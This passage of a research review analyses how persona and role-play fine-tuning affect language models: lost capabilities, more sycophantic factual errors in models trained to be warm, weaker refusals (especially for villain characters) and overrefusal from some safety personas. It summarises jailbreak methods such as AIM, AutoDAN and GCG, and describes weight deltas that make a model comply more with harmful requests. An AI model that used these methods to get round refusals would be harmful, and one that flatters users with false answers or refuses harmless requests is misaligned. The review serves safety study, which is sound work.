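| Benchmark | Change in score, points | Median words before | Median words after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| MATH-500 | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| HumanEval+ | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
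| MMLU | −0.4 | none written | none written |

SmolLM3-3B did worst after training on the biomedical articles. Its IFEval score fell from 71 to 9 percent and its HumanEval+ score from 52 to zero, but its MMLU score fell by only 1 point.

The models had learned to answer briefly. Their training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. When asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, SmolLM3 wrote only one sentence and began it with a capital: "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

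Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by likelihood, using the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers and not text it wrote, so the benchmark could not reveal the problem. Both Maiya and colleagues and Baines and colleagues found small MMLU losses with the same kind of scoring, but the loss in text the model writes could still be larger.

The scoring method may not explain the whole gap, since MMLU also tests different skills from the other benchmarks. A test in which the models wrote out answers to the same MMLU questions would have separated the two explanations. The best evidence that format matters comes from BIG-Bench Hard, where the share of answers that the scoring program couldn't parse rose from 6 to 45 percent. Brevity alone doesn't explain the losses on IFEval, where the pass rate fell by 11 points for instructions about length but by at least 55 for instructions about structure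 or specific content.

A persona delta could cause similar damage if it comes from short, chatty dialogues. KuaiRP is an obvious candidate because its reinforcement learning rewarded spoken replies of no more than 100 characters, but its developers didn't test whether the model could still write a long solution.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to mix the original model's own answers into the training. Before training starts, the model answers 9,600 general instructions, covering instruction following, academic subjects, mathematics, programming and translation. Each training step then uses 32 examples of the new facts and 32 of the saved answers. The loss, which training tries to reduce, has two parts:

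L = L_facts + 0.25 L_replay

L_facts is the usual loss for learning the new answers. L_replay measures how far the model's next-word probabilities have moved from the original model's, averaged over the words of the saved answers.

Replay cut the average decline across the five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4. The models learned the new facts equally well either way, gaining 15.5 points on questions about them with replay and 15.2 without it.

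The penalty's effect depended heavily on the text it was applied to. When Shi and colleagues applied it to the short factual answers, the IFEval score still fell by 43 points. The score fell by 14 points with text that the model had generated without any instruction, and by about 3 with the model's own answers to instructions. In a comparison that used the same loss for both, the average decline was 3.1 points when they replayed the model's own answers and 7.5 points when they replayed the dataset's answers to the same instructions.

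Shi and colleagues also tried LoRA adapters of rank 16 without replay. The average decline was 13.7 points, about half that of full fine-tuning, but the models gained only 5.1 points on the new facts. This agrees with Kuaishou's experience with LoRA, although Shi and colleagues tested only one rank and one learning rate.

Replay's saved answers come from the model before it has a persona, so training on them would pull the model back towards its ordinary voice on general requests. That might suit a game character who occasionally has to do arithmetic, but not an assistant meant to be warm in every answer. Shi and colleagues didn't test this effect or whether replay preserves refusals.

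### Warmth and factual errors

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) found a loss that did not show up on standard benchmarks, even when the model had to write its answers. The study trained five models to be warmer: Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The training data came from 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close, supportive friend and was told to keep the facts unchanged. The researchers trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for the four open models and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o. All five models remained AI assistants, so their deltas encode a speaking style rather than a fictional character.

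The models then wrote free-text answers to four sets of questions. Errors rose by 4.9 percentage points on general trivia, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 8.6 on medicine and 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points fits only some models and conditions.

The increase was larger when users expressed sadness (11.9 points) or stated a false belief (11 points). The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists accuracy for each model. The table shows the percentage-point change after warmth training.

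| Model | Plain question | With a false belief | With sadness | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.2 | −5.2 | −13.0 | −15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | −15.1 | −13.4 | −9.2 | −13.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | −9.7 | −13.2 | −20.8 | −27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −4.8 | −4.5 | −11.5 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −6.8 | −2.3 | −6.9 |

The effect of a user's sadness on accuracy varies a lot between models. It more than doubled the accuracy loss for Qwen and both Llama models, but Mistral-Small and GPT-4o lost less accuracy with a sad user than on plain questions. Testing only plain questions can be misleading, since the smaller Llama model lost almost no accuracy on them but lost 13 points when the user was sad.

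In the most useful control, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same conversations in a cold, direct style and trained Qwen, the larger Llama model and GPT-4o on them. The effect on errors ranged from an increase of 3 points to a decrease of 13, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't reduce accuracy by itself. However, a cold style isn't neutral, and the two sets of replies may differ in other ways, so this control doesn't show exactly how much of the loss comes from warmth.

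The warm models' shorter replies explain little of the increase in errors. Their replies averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the original models, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0. Prompting for warmth had weaker and less consistent effects than training for it. The larger Llama model became 4 points more accurate on plain questions when prompted to be warm.

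The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that the smaller Llama model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. These tests probably didn't reveal the problem because their questions give a model little opportunity to please the user by answering incorrectly. Likelihood scoring can't be the reason, since both tests used written answers.

Refusals of harmful requests on AdvBench also stayed about the same. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that refusals of medical questions fell after warmth training from 633 to 50 for the larger Llama model and from 708 to 56 for the smaller one. The cold version of the larger model refused 710 times, which suggests that warmth caused the drop in that model. The other models showed no such drop.

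Ibrahim and colleagues left these refusals out of the medical scores, so the original Llama models were not scored on some questions that the warm versions answered. If those questions were unusually hard, they account for part of the warm versions' apparent loss in accuracy. The refusal counts are also approximate, because the researchers searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and may have missed refusals in warmer language.

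### What a capability test must include

A capability test for a persona delta should give the same prompts to the original model, the persona model and, if possible, a version with a control adapter. It should score some questions both by likelihood and by written answer. If only the written score falls, the model probably still has the knowledge but has trouble expressing it. The scorer should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones, and the length limit should let a talkative persona finish.

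Evaluators can take format constraints from IFEval, but they need to score length, structure and content separately. They also need to test tool use with requests that call for one function, several functions or none, and score each type separately.

The test also needs conversations of several turns. KuaiRP's developers first trained on 15-turn dialogues and found that the model became much worse after about ten turns, which a test of single replies would not have revealed. They reduced the problem by training on a mix of dialogues from 5 to 25 turns long. Some later turns should ask factual questions after the user has shared bad news or a mistaken belief. Ibrahim and colleagues put the user's feelings and the question in a single message, so it isn't known whether a warm model errs more often as a conversation goes on.

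## How role-play fine-tuning lowers refusal rates

An instruct model trained to play one character usually refuses fewer harmful requests afterwards, sometimes far fewer. The fullest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues' 95 single-character models. On average, these models refused about three quarters of a set of harmful requests, while the original model refused nearly all of them. Refusal rates fell much more for some villains than for benign characters. But training on ordinary instructions and answers, with no persona, can lower refusal rates as much or more, so the character may explain only part of the drop.

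The character results below concern persona deltas themselves, at full strength (α = 1). The results on harmless data concern fine-tuning in general.

### Ninety-five characters

Zhao and colleagues trained each of their 95 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one epoch on its character's data from RoleBench. The dataset has 168,093 samples for 100 characters (95 English and five Chinese), or about 1,700 per character, so each run was short. Some samples use general instructions, and others test what the character knows and remembers.

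The original model refused 98.46 percent of AdvBench's 520 prompts, and the role-play models refused 74.78 percent on average. The original therefore did not refuse about 8 prompts, compared with an average of about 131 for the role-play models. The score for role-play quality, which measures word overlap with RoleBench's reference answers, rose from 19.6 to 27.3 out of 100.

Not all of those 131 replies were necessarily harmful. The GPT-4o judge was shown each question and answer and assessed only whether the answer "explicitly rejects" the question. One of the paper's examples, from BeaverTails, asks what would happen if the user gave their mother bleach to drink. A model trained as Gaston, the vain hunter in Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, replied with a joke and a boast about his own drinking, which is a bad answer but gives no harmful instructions. The original model warned that bleach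 can kill, a good answer that also doesn't explicitly reject the question. This problem is probably smaller on AdvBench, where the prompts are direct instructions to do something harmful.

Zhao and colleagues report no refusal rates for harmless requests, so their results can't show whether the role-play models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just less likely to refuse any request.

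### Three models and two kinds of training

For a closer comparison, the researchers chose ten characters and trained three models to play each one. Four characters are broadly good (D'Artagnan, Stephen Hawking, Queen Catherine and Caesar, the ape leader) and four are broadly bad (Freddy Krueger, Gaston, Deadpool and Dr. Frank-N-Furter). The other two, Stifler from *American Pie* and a five-year-old boy called Jack, are harder to classify. The table gives refusal rates in percent, averaged over the ten characters.

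| Model | Training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 98.46 | 91.40 | 95.33 | 95.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | Full | 76.40 | 69.31 | 73.20 | 72.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | LoRA | 87.75 | 78.77 | 83.43 | 83.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 99.04 | 91.90 | 92.00 | 94.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full | 88.19 | 77.14 | 78.60 | 81.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LoRA | 89.90 | 79.32 | 79.67 | 82.96 |
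| Gemma-2-9B | None | 99.42 | 95.20 | 99.67 | 98.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full | 93.12 | 89.08 | 92.13 | 91.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | LoRA | 85.04 | 85.79 | 86.27 | 85.69 |

Role-play fine-tuning lowered refusal rates on every test for every combination of model and training method. With full fine-tuning, the average drop was 22 points for Llama, 13 for Qwen and 7 for Gemma. With LoRA, it was 11 to 12 points for all three.

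Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA halved the drop in refusal rate on Llama and nearly doubled it on Gemma. The LoRA adapters had rank 32 and changed only two of the matrices in each attention layer, which might limit the damage, but their learning rate was ten times higher than in full fine-tuning (0.0001 instead of 0.00001). Each method used the same learning rate on all three models, and Gemma may have suited the full fine-tuning rate better. Role-play quality doesn't explain the pattern, since the LoRA versions scored slightly higher on it for every model.

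### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, or adds text to it, to get past a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues tested five jailbreaks. In AIM, the attacker tells the model to act as an amoral character. AutoDAN evolves fluent prompts with a genetic algorithm, and GCG searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. Cipher encodes the request, while CodeChameleon encrypts it inside a programming task and supplies the decryption function. The table shows the percentage of attacks refused before and after full fine-tuning.

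| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 100 | 53.2 | 92 | 68.2 | 6 | 7.5 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 29.9 | 47 | 65.7 | 31 | 12.2 |
| GCG | 90 | 56.6 | 88 | 75.8 | 90 | 71.8 |
| Cipher | 75 | 48.8 | 0 | 20.0 | 25 | 77.5 |
| CodeChameleon | 29 | 42.0 | 1 | 7.0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average | 78.8 | 46.1 | 45.6 | 47.3 | 30.4 | 33.9 |

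(The paper prints 35.9 for Gemma's final average, but its five scores average 33.9.)

Llama's average fell by 33 points, about two fifths of its original score, while Qwen and Gemma gained slightly. With LoRA, Llama fell only to 73.3, Qwen rose to 52.3 and Gemma dropped to 26.0.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gains in refusal occur because role-play training makes a model worse at reading encrypted text and code, so it can no longer decode Cipher and CodeChameleon requests. This is possible, but the scores support it only partly. Llama's refusals of Cipher fell by 26 points, whereas the explanation predicts a rise. Qwen's largest gain outside Cipher was against AutoDAN, which uses readable prose. The judge also counted only explicit rejections, and a model that fails to decode a request would more likely give an irrelevant answer, so lost decoding skill should make these attacks less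 successful without necessarily raising the refusal rate.

The Cipher scores also look unreliable. The paper describes 100 prompts for this attack, but every Cipher score for Qwen and Gemma is a multiple of 2.5, which would happen if each of the ten characters had answered only four prompts. Gemma's apparent gain depends entirely on Cipher. Without it, Gemma's average falls from 31.8 to 23.1.

The results are most consistent for GCG attacks, where refusal rates fell by 12 to 33 points on all three models and also fell with LoRA. Overall, there is little reason to think that role-play training protects a model against jailbreaks.

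### Heroes and villains

The averages hide very large differences between characters. After full training, the models refused these shares of harmful requests:

| Character | Refusal rate, percent |
|---|---|
| Freddy Krueger, murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street* | 23.5 |
| Gaston | 44.7 |
| Stephen Hawking | 88.9 |
| Queen Catherine | 94.0 |

Zhao and colleagues don't name the model or test set behind these four figures, but the original models all had refusal rates between 91 and 100 percent on every test. Role-play fine-tuning therefore lowered the refusal rate by at most 6 points for Queen Catherine and by at least 67 points for Freddy Krueger.

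Chance could explain the small gap between Hawking and Queen Catherine, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points. It is harder to say which difference between Freddy Krueger's training data and Queen Catherine's is responsible for the larger gap. The obvious explanation is that a murderer's lines teach a model to express enjoyment of harm, but the two datasets may also differ in size, answer length or how many questions come from the character's own story.

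As part of their repair method, Zhao and colleagues counted the training answers that became more probable when the role-play prompt also included an instruction to ignore morality and law. These answers made up 40 percent of the data for Freddy Krueger and 41 percent for Gaston, but 27 percent for Queen Catherine and 20 percent for Hawking. The measure separates the villains from the other characters but poorly predicts how much refusal rates fall. Gaston's share is slightly higher than Freddy Krueger's, yet the Gaston model refused almost twice as often.

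Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, labelled 21 of RoleBench's 95 characters as villains and trained LLaMA-3-8B on mixtures in which villains supplied 0 to 50 percent of the dialogues. As the share rose, scores for recognising offensive and biased content fell steadily, while knowledge of the roles and imitation of their style improved. This is good evidence that villain dialogues affect safety in a way that other role-play dialogues don't. However, the safety questions were multiple choice, so they didn't test refusals directly. The researchers also don't say whether they started from the instruct version of the model, and the base version would have had little refusal training to lose.

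Villains alone probably can't account for the average loss of refusals across all 95 characters. If each of the 21 villains refused as rarely as Freddy Krueger, the other 74 characters would have to average 89 percent to produce the overall rate of 74.78 percent. An average of 89 percent is about 9 points below the original model's rate, and the others' average would be even lower if the villains refused more often than Freddy Krueger. The calculation is rough, since his rate may come from a different test, but it suggests that many characters who aren't villains also lost refusals. The paper's opening example is Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful tone becomes a way to justify a harmful answer.

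Training a model to play a villain can lower its refusal rate without reducing its capabilities. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found near-zero changes in MMLU scores after training on malicious characters, whereas Maiya and colleagues found a large drop for their misaligned Llama.

### Refusals lost to harmless data

Before any of these role-play studies, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on common, benign datasets reduced the safety of aligned models, though less than harmful data did. If this also happens with RoleBench, some of the drop in refusals would occur whichever character the model was trained to play.

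Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study on newer models, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using five harmless datasets: Alpaca and Dolly (general instructions with answers), Code-Alpaca (programming instructions), GSM8K (mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They used 1,600 examples per run and repeated each run with three random seeds.

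They then gave each model 288 harmful requests from AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench. A judge model separated real compliance from refusals, evasive answers and incoherent text. The table shows the percentage of requests that selected models complied with, averaged over the three seeds.

| Model and training | Before | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
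| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.7 | 46.9 | 45.2 | 38.9 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 0.7 | 79.3 | 68.9 | 78.7 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-8B, LoRA | 3.1 | 25.6 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, full | 3.1 | 47.2 | 46.5 | 62.1 | not run | not run |
| Gemma-3-12B, LoRA | 7.3 | 20.6 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | 2.1 | 17.0 | 19.0 | 15.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Fine-tuning on general instructions seriously weakened refusals, while fine-tuning on mathematics and medical questions mostly did not. One exception, not shown in the table, was GSM8K, which raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. RoleBench contains general instructions, which makes it more like Alpaca than GSM8K, so it would probably weaken refusals somewhat even without the character content.

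Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, led to larger losses in refusal than role-play fine-tuning did. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 79 percent of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on Alpaca. Zhao and colleagues' ten role-play versions of Llama-3-8B failed to refuse an average of 24 percent of AdvBench requests, even with evasive answers counted as failures. Fine-tuning itself could easily account for the entire average loss from role-play.

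These results are not directly comparable. Cao and colleagues used twice the learning rate for both kinds of training, and their smaller batches meant about four times as many updates. They also used a later version of Llama. With the lower learning rate and fewer updates used for role-play, training on plain instructions might have reduced refusals much less.

Queen Catherine's model was fine-tuned in the same general way as the others, but its refusal rate barely fell. This fine-tuning may do little damage by itself, in which case most of the loss in the other models comes from their characters. Or it may do damage that her regal, cautious manner makes up for. The data are consistent with both explanations.

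Researchers could separate the effect of a character's voice from the effect of fine-tuning itself by training a control model on the same RoleBench instructions as the character models, but with answers in a neutral voice. They would need to train the control and each character model several times, because Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed typically moved harmful compliance by 5 points and once by 26.

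On current evidence, most of the drop in refusal rate for Freddy Krueger probably comes from the persona and the kind of text it brings with it. Fine-tuning alone is enough to explain a drop of around 10 points for an ordinary, decent character.

### Did a role prompt contribute?

The losses that Zhao and colleagues measured probably come from the deltas, not from a role prompt. Role-play products normally describe the character in a system prompt, and if the researchers had used one when testing the trained models but not the original, it would have caused some of the measured loss. Their account of the safety tests mentions no role prompt, so the models probably received only the harmful requests.

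The researchers also tested prompts on the original Llama in a separate experiment. A prompt giving the character's name and profile raised the role-play score from 19.6 to 21.5, about a quarter of the gain from training. They did not report a refusal rate for this prompt. When they added an instruction to ignore moral and legal constraints, refusals on BeaverTails fell from 91.4 to 63.3 percent, but this drop reflects both the role and the instruction to misbehave.

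Persona prompts can weaken refusals without any such instruction. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona initially followed more harmful requests than models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. Their refusal rate for harmful requests moved back towards the ordinary rate as the conversation went on. A prompt and a delta together might therefore weaken refusals more than either alone, at least in the first few replies, although the Zhao experiments don't test this.

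Prompting and training may differ more for villains than for other characters. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that safety training makes prompted models less convincing as morally ambiguous or villainous characters. Fine-tuning on a villain's lines changes the weights that encode the model's refusal training, while a prompt leaves them unchanged. A developer who trains a delta because prompted villains seem too nice may therefore remove the refusal behaviour that made them seem that way.

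### Did short training answers contribute?

Zhao and colleagues cut training answers off after 128 tokens, or roughly 95 words. They didn't try other limits, but this one probably made little difference to whether the models refused, because it kept the beginnings of answers, where a model usually starts either refusing or helping. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. Cao and colleagues also found that when models lose refusals, the accompanying internal change appears just before the answer begins, even though the models still register the request as harmful.

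The limit might have increased the loss slightly. If training averages its error over all the tokens in an answer, a shorter answer gives more weight to its opening. The limit might also have affected how complete harmful answers were, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

### Role-play training on newer models

The closest work on newer models doesn't repeat the 95-character experiment, and some of it shows the opposite effect. In the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on game characters raised its refusal rate on adversarial prompts from 42.5 to 73.5 percent, and the rate for a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 31.5 to 70.9 percent.

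These models had far more room to improve than Llama, which already refused 98 percent of AdvBench prompts. Their training dialogues also included users who tried to make the game character break role, and the developers credit the role-play data with teaching refusals. The film character's training, by contrast, was never meant to cover unwelcome requests. The results don't show how Qwen3-8B's refusal rate would have changed on AdvBench, or if it had been trained without those dialogues.

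Pang and colleagues used a role to make models safer. They had a large model answer personality and values questionnaires as an honest, kind and principled character. They then expanded the answers into varied scenarios, added a small number of refused jailbreaks, and fine-tuned four smaller base models and two smaller instruct models on this data. Safety improved substantially in most of the base models and in some tests of the instruct models. The improvement can't all be attributed to the character, because the data included explicit refusals. Only the results from the two instruct models bear directly on how a persona delta affects refusals, since the base models had no prior refusal training to lose.

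## How personality traits change refusals

A delta that changes a single personality trait can make a model refuse more or less often. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests. Raising it made the model comply with fewer, but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

Some developers have trained personas specifically to make models safer. Refusal rates usually rise, though much of the increase seems to come from the explicit refusals or the training method used with the persona.

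The trait results below are about persona deltas themselves. The work on safe personas mixes persona text with other safety training, so its results are partly evidence about fine-tuning in general.

### Agreeableness and harmful requests

*Persona Cartography* tested how the trait adapters described earlier affect refusals. The adapter that suppresses agreeableness raised compliance on CoCoNot, a test of requests that a model should not simply fulfil. The adapter that amplifies agreeableness reduced compliance with harmful prompts on WildJailbreak, but it also made the model decline more benign ones.

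The low-agreeableness model complied more, which is surprising because the training text defined agreeableness partly as trust and compliance, traits that should make a model easier to persuade. But the definition also included altruism and concern for others, which should make a model more likely to refuse when an answer could hurt someone. The altruistic part seems to have had more effect than the compliant part. If so, the low-agreeableness model complied more because it gave less weight to the consequences, not because it was more deferential to the user.

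That explanation is plausible but untested. Separate adapters for compliance and altruism would show whether the two have opposite effects on refusals. Some of the effect of low agreeableness may come from the size of the change, since instruct models start out agreeable. CoCoNot also includes harmless requests, so breaking down the results by request type would show how much of the extra compliance was dangerous.

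With high agreeableness, the model declined both harmful and harmless requests more often. It seems to have become more cautious in general rather than better at recognising harm.

Baines and colleagues ran these safety tests only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although they trained adapters for six models. Agreeableness might have a weaker or different effect on a model with another kind of refusal training.

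### Adding conscientiousness

None of the ten adapters reduced harmful compliance on WildJailbreak while keeping refusals of benign prompts low. The high-conscientiousness adapter changed harmful compliance only slightly and barely affected benign prompts, so it was not much use alone.

Combining it with the high-agreeableness adapter worked much better. Baines and colleagues added both deltas to the model, each at its own scale:

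θ′ = θ_instruct + α_A φ_A + α_C φ_C

Here φ_A and φ_C are the deltas for high agreeableness and high conscientiousness. The combined model kept most of the reduction in harmful compliance, with little overrefusal.

Perhaps a conscientious model reads a request more carefully and is less likely to refuse because of an alarming word. But the researchers also adjusted the scales when they combined the adapters. If the agreeableness adapter was weaker in the combination than alone, the lower scale may account for some of the drop in overrefusal. Testing the agreeableness adapter alone at the same scale would separate the two effects.

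The result does show that when one trait's delta reduces refusals, a second delta can offset part of the drop without further training. Anyone with the weights can also add a low-agreeableness delta to make a model more compliant with harmful requests, although they could already do this by fine-tuning it on harmful answers.

### Side effects of the control adapter

Besides affecting unwarranted apologies, the control adapter changed how Gemma-3-27B-IT behaved in eight-turn conversations about unsolvable problems. The original model's responses became increasingly frustrated and desperate in these conversations.

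Baines and colleagues found a similar pattern in the weights. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the main directions along which a set of points differ, on the original Llama model and its ten trait adapters. One of the minor directions cleanly separated the original from all ten adapters, which suggests that training changes the weights in a common way whatever the trait. They tried to make cleaner adapters by shifting them along this direction, but the adapters then lost their intended traits, so the common change apparently can't just be subtracted.

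In a study without a control, side effects of the training procedure matter most when the change in refusals is small. If the procedure alone lowered the refusal rate by 5 points, it would account for most of a 7-point drop but little of a 70-point one.

Comparing opposite poles of a trait can partly substitute for a control. The high- and low-agreeableness adapters came from the same procedure but moved harmful compliance in opposite directions. A side effect common to both adapters could not by itself explain this, so agreeableness very probably affects refusals. The comparison is imperfect because the clearest results for the two poles come from different benchmarks.

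### Warm assistants and disagreeable users

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that low-agreeableness data protects a model. The disagreeable speaker in their data is the user, so this only appears to contradict the agreeableness result. Their main method trains the assistant to answer rude or sceptical users warmly while calming them down, which is closer to high agreeableness than to low.

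They first compared 1,431 conversations with disagreeable users to 1,431 ordinary empathetic conversations. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each of three chat models did not refuse after LoRA training.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 59.7 | 36.7 |
| EmpatheticDialogues, talk about emotional situations | 75.0 | 88.3 | 59.0 |
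| ESConv, emotional support | 55.3 | 44.3 | 41.0 |
| Conversations with disagreeable users | 36.0 | 43.3 | 34.3 |

(A fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, failed to refuse 94 percent of requests before any training. It was almost certainly the version without instruction training, so it had few refusals to lose.)

Training on EmpatheticDialogues lowered refusals by 22 to 35 points, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused about as much of AdvBench as the originals. The difference may come from the training replies, because Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote full ChatGPT answers to sound warmer, while the replies in EmpatheticDialogues are sympathetic chat about feelings.

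In a second experiment, Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o rewrite a set of ordinary conversations for training. Training on versions where only the user's messages were made disagreeable recovered much of the safety that generic warmth training had lost, but the models were not reliably warmer than the originals. Also rewriting the assistant's replies to be warm and calming restored the warmth and kept the safety. This combination scored better than generic warmth training on both safety tests for all four models, but only three of the eight differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, two of them on Llama.

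The scoring method is also more likely to count calming replies as refusals. The program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of about 30 phrases, including "I'm sorry". A model that has learned to soothe angry users will apologise often, whether or not it then helps. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model answers a request for violent instructions by apologising, saying it isn't sure what the user means and offering to help if the user explains. The researchers call this a warm refusal, but the reply doesn't rule out helping. They also did not test refusals of harmless requests.

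### Training on personality statements

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, tried to make models safer without showing them any harmful requests. They trained the models on 66 short statements like those in personality questionnaires. In the main version, every statement describes something undesirable, such as "I insult people", and the right answer is always "I do not agree with this statement". The statements concern agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism).

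At each step of the adversarial training, an optimiser searches for a limited change to the model's internal activations that would make it agree with the bad statement. The training then adjusts a rank-64 LoRA adapter so that the model disagrees despite that change. After 30 steps, which took minutes on one GPU, Qwen3-8B gave harmful answers to almost none of the HarmBench requests, whether direct or disguised by one of five jailbreak methods. Its scores on MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA barely changed.

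The same recipe helped Mistral-7B, which started with much weaker refusals. After eight steps, its rate of harmful answers to direct requests fell from 79 to 33 percent.

A model trained to reject statements might reject everything, so Merzouk and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on 1,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. The original model already refused 53 percent of them, because the benchmark's creators had selected prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly. The personality-trained model refused 66 percent. A third version, which was given the same kind of adversarial training on thousands of harmful prompts, refused 99 percent. Personality training therefore made the model safer but added 13 points of overrefusal, a meaningful increase but much smaller than the 46 points added by the usual method of training on harmful prompts.

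It is less clear that the personality content made the model safer. The researchers also trained versions on inverted answers, so that the model agreed that it insults people, on shuffled answers, and on irrelevant traits such as artistic interests. All of these eventually reached low rates of harmful answers too, but they lost much more general ability than the main version. At the point where each version gave harmful answers to 5 percent of requests, the main version scored at least 19 percent higher than any other on a shortened MMLU.

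The adversarial training can suppress harmful answers whatever personality it teaches, perhaps partly because a damaged model can't write any useful answer. The right personality content seems to limit that damage. This matters to developers, but it is a weaker claim than saying a good character makes a model refuse.

### Creeds and plain refusals

Zhang (2026) tested the persona wording more directly in *Beyond Creed*. The hypothesis was that a model would refuse more reliably if it learned safety as part of its identity instead of as a list of rules. Zhang had a teacher model answer the same requests under differently worded versions of twelve core safety rules.

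In the first version, the rules are plain principles for an AI assistant. In the second, the assistant believes in "the faith of the Borrowed Spark" and follows the commandments of a Saint Lumina. The third uses the same creed and adds examples in which the assistant describes what it is and reflects on its commitments. The last keeps the creed's safety commitments, removes the religion and all talk of identity, and has a more direct and professional tone.

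Each version had 130 training examples, made up of 70 refusals of harmful requests, 30 refusals of jailbreaks and 30 ordinary helpful answers. The self-description version replaced 20 of the helpful answers with its statements of identity. Zhang trained rank-16 adapters on three instruct models and tested them on 320 HarmBench requests. Two judge models scored the replies, and a human reviewer settled disagreements and borderline cases without knowing which model had written them. The table gives refusal rates in percent.

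| Training text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 59.4 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| Plain rules | 64.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 | 59.4 |
| Creed | 67.8 | 62.8 | 57.5 | 62.7 |
| Creed with self-description | 63.7 | 63.4 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| No identity | 74.4 | 74.1 | 76.9 | 75.1 |

The creed did slightly better than plain rules, but the version with no identity did much better than either on every model. Adding self-description to the creed lowered refusals on Llama and Gemma and made almost no difference on Qwen. This is surprising because the self-descriptions replaced ordinary helpful answers, and training on fewer of those should, if anything, make a model refuse more.

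These results are good evidence that a model can gain refusals from this kind of training without identity language. They don't show that identity language does harm, because the winning version also had shorter, more decisive refusals, which may have been easier to learn from 130 examples. A creed with equally blunt refusals might have done as well.

Some of the extra refusals also have little to do with danger. HarmBench includes 80 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. On Qwen, the no-identity version refused about 36 more requests than the creed version, and 26 of those extra refusals were for copyright requests. On Gemma, a few replies counted as copyright refusals were confused requests for more context.

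Zhang suggests that the no-identity training may have made the models more inclined to refuse in general, but did not test harmless requests. Stable MMLU and ARC scores can't rule out overrefusal as an explanation, contrary to Zhang's argument, because those tests consist of academic questions that a model has no reason to refuse. More than three quarters of the training examples were refusals, so some overrefusal is likely.

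### Safe-role training

The best argument for using a persona as a safety aid comes from harmless requests. Pang and colleagues compared training on their kind and principled character with ordinary refusal training, using the same jailbreak questions. The ordinary version replaced the character's answers with general conversations, and its refusals contained no trace of the role. The two datasets had almost exactly the same number of tokens.

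They also trained both versions on smaller datasets. The smaller safe-role set kept the character's answers to personality and values questionnaires but left out the everyday scenarios based on them, so refusals made up a larger share of the data. The table shows percentages for the two instruct models. Attack success is the average share of harmful answers across five safety tests, and harmless compliance is the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the model answered fully.

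| Model and dataset | Attack success, original | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, safe role | Harmless compliance, ordinary | Harmless compliance, safe role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, with scenarios | 24.1 | 20.6 | 21.9 | 26.4 | 42.8 |
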